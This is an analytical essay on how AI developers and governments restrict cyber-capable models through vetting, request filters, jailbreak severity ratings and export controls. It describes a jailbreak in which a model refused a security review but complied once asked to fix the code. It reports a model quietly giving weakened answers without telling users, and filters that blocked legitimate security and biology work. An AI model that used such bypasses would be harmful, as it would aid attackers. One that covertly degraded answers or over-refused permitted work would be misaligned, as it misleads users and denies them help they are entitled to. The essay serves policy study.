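This problem grows with the number of users. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If it approved 200,000 users and one in 10,000 meant harm, the scheme would include 20 attackers. Monitoring might catch some of them, but reviewers would have to distinguish their attacks from many thousands of authorised ones that look much the same.

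More thorough checks would keep out more bad applicants but delay the good ones. AppSec Santa describes a lone researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and had an application approved that afternoon. That speed helps honest researchers but leaves little time for investigation. The stricter reviews for Red Team Access are currently taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic compromises by lightly checking people who want to do defensive work and more thoroughly checking those who want to build attacks.

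A developer can also give people the results of a restricted model without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, where someone can try to steer the model toward harmful uses. In August the company started running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a business customer's code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches, but doesn't let the customer ask the model for an exploit.

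This probably reduces the risk considerably, because an attacker would have to build the exploit some other way. Some risk remains, since a list of real flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it for scanning.

### Defenders who are left out

Vetting can leave defenders worse off even when it works as planned, because attackers do not wait for approval. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the limits on Astra, saying that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

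Small companies and volunteers have particular trouble getting access. GPT-6 Cyber went only to approved organisations in Daybreak Red. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argued that such limits protect companies that can afford the compliance work but leave independent maintainers exposed. Large companies depend on software that those maintainers write, so a flaw in a volunteer's project can also affect an approved bank.

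The objection is strongest for the top levels. A volunteer, however skilled, can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but not for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Anthropic has a separate route for small testing firms, which requires two certified testers, public information about the firm's services, proof of recent work and a business registration at least a year old, so a new firm would have to wait even if its staff were excellent.

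Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when Glasswing began and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits in August. OpenAI says approved partners can build its cyber models into security products and services, so a small company could buy the protection without passing the checks itself. However, credits don't give unpaid maintainers more time to review patches, and a company that buys a partner's product depends on that partner's choice of what to scan.

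Foreign defenders' access is less certain, partly because the US government influences who gets it. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June were based in more than 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But after that month's export controls, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, says access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organisations in September.

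The October rules appear to admit foreign firms again, since one of the accreditations Anthropic accepts, CHECK, is a British government scheme. But at the highest level, a power company outside the US would need to satisfy reviewers working with the US government. Leaders at the G7 summit reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Such an agreement could give defenders in allied countries more dependable access than a company's invitation, but it would not help defenders in countries outside the agreement.

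### Who decides who is trusted

A developer that vets users also decides which security companies can offer the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of Glasswing's original partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over competitors that Anthropic had not chosen.

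The developers also profit from the arrangement. Axios noted that selective access lets them limit dangerous abilities while still charging for them. Companies apply to join Google's Fairwind Program through their Google Cloud account team, which normally deals with sales. This doesn't prove that any company has favoured its best customers, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one had.

Published criteria help. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access. Anthropic now lists the evidence it accepts, gives applicants any lower access level they qualify for while they wait for a higher one, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It still keeps "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants who think a decision is unfair can submit better evidence, but the same company reviews it.

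Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually run large security projects. Such a body could also hear appeals and check whether decisions favour paying customers. Governments could control access instead, and the US government did approve the first customers of GPT-5.6 Sol, but officials might refuse a capable defender for political or diplomatic reasons.

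### When a stage should end

A staged release is supposed to widen, but none of the three companies set a measurable condition for when that would happen. On 2 June Anthropic said it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5. The release was compatible with the statement because Fable 5's filters blocked a lot of legitimate security work, so they were not the precise safeguards Anthropic was looking for. But a defender planning repairs around the 2 June statement could not have predicted the release.

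Argon's thirteen-day stage is even harder to interpret. Google may have confirmed in that time that the model's safeguards worked, which would be a good reason to release it. But thirteen days is very little time for repairs. At 150 repairs a month, defenders in the example would fix about 65 of the 1,000 flaws. Google also had a commercial reason to move quickly. It was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

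A developer could instead announce a condition for general release at the start. A fixed date would let defenders plan, but they might not have finished by then. Waiting until maintainers had patched a certain share of the reported flaws would fit the purpose better, but a few slow maintainers could delay the release for everyone. The developer could also wait until outside testers had tried and failed to get past the safeguards within an agreed time. Any of these conditions would need an exception for the release of an equally capable open-weight model, because attackers could then download that model while unapproved defenders were still waiting for the restricted one.

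## Filtering what the public can ask of a capable model

A developer can filter the requests a model answers instead of vetting the people who use it. The developer can then sell a powerful model to people it knows nothing about, as long as the filters can identify dangerous requests. In June 2026 Anthropic relied on filters to release Fable 5 to the public, while limiting Mythos 5 to approved partners.

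### How one model becomes two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but differ in the software around the model. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. At launch, Anthropic also planned a third version of the model for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones on.

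Suppose a programmer building an online shop with Fable 5 asks it to add a shopping basket. The request reaches Anthropic's servers and doesn't trigger the classifiers, so Fable 5 writes the code. The classifiers then check the code as well.

The programmer then asks for code to break into a competitor's shop. This time a classifier flags the request and stops Fable 5 from answering. The system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the programmer. Opus may also decline, but if it answers, the programmer still gets less help than Fable 5 could have given.

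Fable 5 may itself refuse a request that gets past the classifiers. Anthropic also reviews stored traffic later, which can reveal an attack split across many harmless-looking requests.

When a filter flags a harmless request by mistake, sending it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. A nurse who asks about a blood test still gets an answer from Opus, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic could therefore make its filters stricter. This is safe only while the fallback model is much less dangerous than the main one, so Anthropic has to reconsider which model to use as its models improve. By August, biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5.

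According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 at launch gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. Hidden limits also make mistakes harder to correct, because users can report a fallback they see but may take a weakened answer as a sign that the model is bad at the task.

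### Where Anthropic draws the line

After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, test attacks, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until access controls improve |
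| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. Defenders, for example, regularly practise evading security software to see whether their own would detect the attempt. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with such activities because it thinks attackers gain far more from that help than defenders do.

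In the high-risk category, legitimate and criminal requests may be worded identically. The difference is whether the target's owner has given permission, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI apply fewer filters to vetted users.

The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for vulnerabilities depends on marginal uplift. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many public models can also find, but wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 can find. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, since nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The line should also move whenever another company releases a better model.

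### The safety margin

Every classifier makes mistakes, so a developer has to decide which kind it prefers. Anthropic only lets a request through if it looks very clearly safe, which means deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, described the approach as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

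The margin also makes many jailbreaks less serious. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and only requests above 60 would really help an attacker. A developer with no safety margin blocks everything above 60. If someone then discovers a jailbreak that makes any request look 20 points safer, requests that should have scored between 60 and 80 get through, and all of them are harmful.

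If the developer had blocked everything above 30, the same jailbreak would let through only requests that should have scored between 30 and 50, none of which is harmful. But everyone with an honest request that scores between 30 and 60 would get the weaker model.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it works on requests in the safety margin but not on harmful ones. The margin offers little protection against a universal jailbreak. In the example, a technique that lowered every score by 70 points would defeat both filters.

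Anthropic classed the jailbreak behind the June export order as minor, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that its exact severity "remains contested". Researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in its defence that weaker models could do the same. But it intends Fable 5 to block requests to build exploits, so that one answer was arguably more than a minor breach.

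### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The argument was hard to settle because companies and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It scores low if a weaker public model could do the same, and high if it would greatly speed up even an expert. Unreliable output lowers the score, since the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.
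- **Breadth** is how many different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. It scores high if a single prompt is enough and low if the attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

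Anthropic's fuller draft, published after Fable 5 returned, adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Assessors may raise the calculated severity level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

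Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Unlike a CVSS base score, which describes the flaw itself and should stay the same over time, a jailbreak's CJS level can fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak. That makes sense for a measure of added danger, but it also means that if one company released a very capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models would look less serious.

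Adding up the scores can also understate the risk from a technique that someone has already found. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, even if a foreign intelligence agency has already done that work and can use it. Assessors could raise the level, but only if they suspected that the agency had the technique.

Other companies have since taken up the idea. On 1 September OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed one that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These closely match three of Anthropic's original criteria.

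A rating system also depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic set up a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the programme as unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the programme does not cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons. AI Frontiers adds that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely.

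### Why most flagged requests are harmless

If very few requests are harmful, even a good filter mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it flags 9.9 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged request in 500 is harmful.

The table compares this filter with two others. All the figures are invented.

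| Per 100,000 requests | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Harmful requests missed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 5,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged requests | 1 in 506 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 112 |

Cutting the share of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% spares about 4,000 of them. It doesn't stop any more harmful requests, but a reviewer who spent one minute on each flag could check them all in about 17 hours instead of 83. About 99% of the flags would still be wrong. For half of them to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

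If a developer reduces wrongful flags just by making the filter more lenient, the filter can miss ten times as many harmful requests, as the last column shows. Whether that is worth it depends on what a missed request could lead to. Sparing 4,000 people an interruption might be worth the extra risk if the worst outcome were a defaced website, but not if it were a biological weapon.

The result also depends on who is asking. Suppose a group of suspicious accounts sends 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first filter would flag 990 harmful requests and 4,950 harmless ones, so one flag in six would be right. A developer can therefore justify treating such accounts more strictly. OpenAI does this with Astra, which refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. The company's monitoring also takes in more context for those users.

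### What the measurements show

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags as well as wrongful ones, and it counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it can't be used directly in this calculation. It is also an average over all users. If 2% of sessions concerned security and the filters triggered in every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%, even though Fable 5 would be almost useless for security work.

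Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal one. That is about six months of full-time work for one person, which a criminal group or a government could easily exceed. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic aims to make such jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect attackers before they do much damage.

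In another test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful ones, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The result is encouraging, but a determined attacker could invent a new technique or spread a request over a long conversation.

How much it costs to jailbreak a model may be more informative than whether it passes or fails a test. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, which makes the comparison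 more useful than one between different companies' own tests.

In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The share that got past refusal fell by about four fifths, from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra. OpenAI credits new methods of training the model to refuse. Its products also have classifiers around the model, including some that monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text, so they may still block a request that Astra fails to refuse. The refusal rates don't measure how often Astra refuses legitimate requests.

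Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 51% of the time against Astra and 95% against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that notices the first few can close the account. Monitoring across many requests is therefore an important addition to a filter that judges them one at a time.

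A model could get a perfect score on any of these jailbreak tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tries to correct for this by measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one in which the testers use common jailbreak techniques.

### Loosening the biology filter

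Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it was not sure that its older, narrower filter for bioweapons was still enough. In one test, Anthropic's models used general reasoning to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, and they did better than specialised protein models. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

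Legitimate research can look alarming. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that blocked every question about isolating toxins would have hindered that work.

Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail and asking experts for comments. It produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on 7 August that the change had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its testing.

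The change mostly benefits clinicians and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so professional drug developers gain much less. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research but did not publish a miss rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new classifier resembles the second filter in the table, which wrongly flags fewer requests without missing more harmful ones, or the third, which wrongly flags fewer but misses more harmful ones.

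The update supports Anthropic's decision to start with a very broad filter. The company says waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology. But for two months, biologists bore nearly all the burden of that decision.

### Complaints from programmers and security researchers

Security specialists had a similar experience. By Moussouris's account, Fable 5 refused code reviews in June. Those reviews belong in Anthropic's low-risk category if other models can find the same flaws, and Anthropic blocks much of that category as part of the safety margin. Anthropic classes secure coding and debugging as benign, so by its own standards blocking either is probably a mistake. The classifier that helped end the export order made such mistakes more common.

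By July the complaints were widespread. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, described researchers being refused even when they had the product owner's permission. Some said the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal after that. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stopped work as soon as it recognised a security task.

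Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A filter that lets users search for flaws but blocks exploits therefore leaves some defenders with unproven reports, which Cloudflare found slow to judge.

Other researchers were less affected. Some use AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write supporting tools, and look for the vulnerabilities themselves. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer at Crowdfense, said his colleagues prefer to use models on their own machines to find and exploit flaws, so that valuable discoveries stay in the company. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, thinks the filters push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models.

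Anthropic and OpenAI replied by citing their programmes for vetted users. Anthropic said it aimed to block plainly harmful work, such as ransomware and mass data theft, without cutting researchers off from dual-use abilities. Researchers wanted the companies to admit more vetted teams, explain more clearly what they allow, and act against particular abuses instead of blocking whole categories of request.

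Vetting may help a professional tester, but it does little for a programmer who asks for a safer login page and gets the weaker model, because they may not think of the task as security work, let alone apply to a cyber programme. Some of Astra's users are in a similar position. OpenAI warned that its safety checks could pause or stop work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including tasks an agent had been running for a long time.

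## Export controls on access to a model

Anthropic's filters let it sell Fable 5 to the public for three days before the US government restricted the model. The government used export controls, which normally require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. It had never used them to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

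### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, tested Fable 5's safeguards. They found that the model refused to review code for security problems but complied when asked to repair the code.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to senior officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, but it could not find out what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

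Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a general way around the safeguards. Officials later said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security.

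The order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours because it could not sort its users by nationality.

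The shutdown alarmed politicians in allied countries. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks it went through the evidence with Amazon and the government.

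On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the risk of a model reaching people who should not have it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the ban on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That makes sense if officials cared mostly about who the users were, because they had approved every organisation on the list, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

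Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

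Anthropic had also changed Fable 5's filters, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so it is hard to judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

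The benefit may also be small. Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, so an attacker might get much the same answer from it unless its safeguards stop the request.

### A faulty safeguard or a dangerous ability

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). This is the usual account of a defective product whose maker will neither repair nor recall it. Amazon's investment in Anthropic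 gives the warning some credibility, because Amazon had little to gain from a false alarm about a company it partly owns.

Anthropic disputes that the failure was serious. It tested less capable models on the same flaws, and many of them found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

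These tests are good evidence that Amazon's report showed no marginal uplift, but weaker evidence that the technique could never provide any. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and a task that a weak model can do is little evidence of what a strong one might do with a harder target. A better test would use the technique to look for flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but Anthropic's account does not mention such a test.

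Katie Moussouris denies that there was a bypass. In her piece for Luta Security, she argues that Amazon's prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so the model was doing what a defender would want. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, though Anthropic had asked her to review the report. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that an attacker could make the same requests.

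Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an order based on weak safeguards, but officials could have agreed and still thought the model's ability too dangerous to risk even a little of it getting past them.

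Much of what the government did fits the explanation that it restricted the models because of their capability. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered without the cyber safeguards. Its users needed no jailbreak, so a flaw in Fable 5's filters cannot explain why the government restricted Mythos 5.

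Capability alone does not explain how the order ended, because the models were as capable on 1 July as on 12 June. Only the filter and Anthropic's promises had changed. The June order was therefore a capability-based restriction triggered by a suspected defect. The government singled out the models because of their capability, but doubts about the safeguards explain why it acted when it did and what remedy it accepted.

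Some observers suspected a political motive. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, celebrated the June order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. But an unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had not helped, because the administration saw her as a political opponent. If the government had published a threshold, outsiders could have checked whether it treated other companies' models the same way.

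### The letter and its legal basis

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through a public list of which items need a licence for which destinations. For Anthropic it instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally involves.

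The department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). One of those letters might bar a manufacturer from supplying a single factory. The June letter applied to every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

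The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval and that this one had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is 15 CFR 744.22, part of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

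A worldwide ban fits that provision badly, because most foreign users have no connection to those services. The government's best defence is probably the risk of diversion, since an account registered in Canada could be a front for Chinese intelligence and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell. Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a restriction on that basis covering every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

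The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 USC 4817(b)(1)), allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This description fits a new AI model better, and the controls are not limited to a few hostile countries. But the licence requirement applied to exports and transfers, so under either provision the government had to show that Anthropic exports something when it lets a foreigner use a model.

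### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an American chip company that shows controlled designs to a French engineer in Seattle has exported them to France. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

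The rule depends on what counts as a "release". A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release because it doesn't reveal anything.

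The bureau's position on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. By that reasoning, American design software is not exported when a foreign architect uses it online, because the architect receives drawings but not the software. Companies have relied on the opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

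The government could reply that a model's answers gradually transfer its abilities, because a competitor can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of doing this. If the competitor's model gains enough of the original's ability, the difference between using a model and acquiring it becomes less clear.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Someone with the object code can work out much of the source code, slowly and with difficulty. The deemed-export rule nonetheless excludes object code, so the possibility of laborious copying does not seem to be enough to trigger the rule. The comparison is imperfect because distillation can be automated and might copy a useful skill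 without recovering the original weights. It still favours Anthropic's users, who receive even less of the product than someone with object code.

The government's case has another gap. Export law defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify the items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were required.

### Controlling weights, outputs or access

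The legal difficulties are different if the government controls a model's weights or its answers instead of access to it. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it.

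If Lutnick had applied export controls only to the weights, Fable 5's customers would probably have noticed nothing, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The controls would have affected foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that they could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

A control on outputs would apply to particular answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some of these answers because it defines controlled information by its content. For example, a design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer emails it or a model writes it.

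The Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four US developers would produce export-controlled information, using direct questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything from the answers to check their accuracy, so the test does not show whether the information would work in practice.

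Controlling a model's outputs would leave harmless uses unrestricted. An exploit for a power company's computers might need a licence, while a recipe or a history essay would not. Rozenshtein thinks some cyber outputs could arguably qualify as technology, because export rules cover equipment and software for cyberattacks and the information needed to develop or use them. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models rather than any category of output.

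Such a control would be very hard to obey. Just Security concludes that the developer of a closed model would usually be the exporter. Civil liability is strict (it doesn't depend on fault), so a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer. The developer would also have to know each user's nationality and location, because the same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export when given to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. An expert can take hours to classify a technical document, but the developer would need a decision before every answer from the model.

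Lutnick instead controlled access to the running models. This spared Anthropic from classifying each answer, but it blocked a French student asking for help with an essay as well as a spy asking for an exploit. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses the border in such cases. Controlling access is therefore the most direct way to restrict a dangerous ability, but it has the least support in export law.

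The bureau could make future controls more predictable by publishing the technical characteristics that concern it on its public list. Mayer Brown suggests doing this through a holding category called 0Y521. The entry would in effect be a capability threshold that every developer could read in advance, but it would not settle whether using a model remotely is an export.

### Published material and free speech

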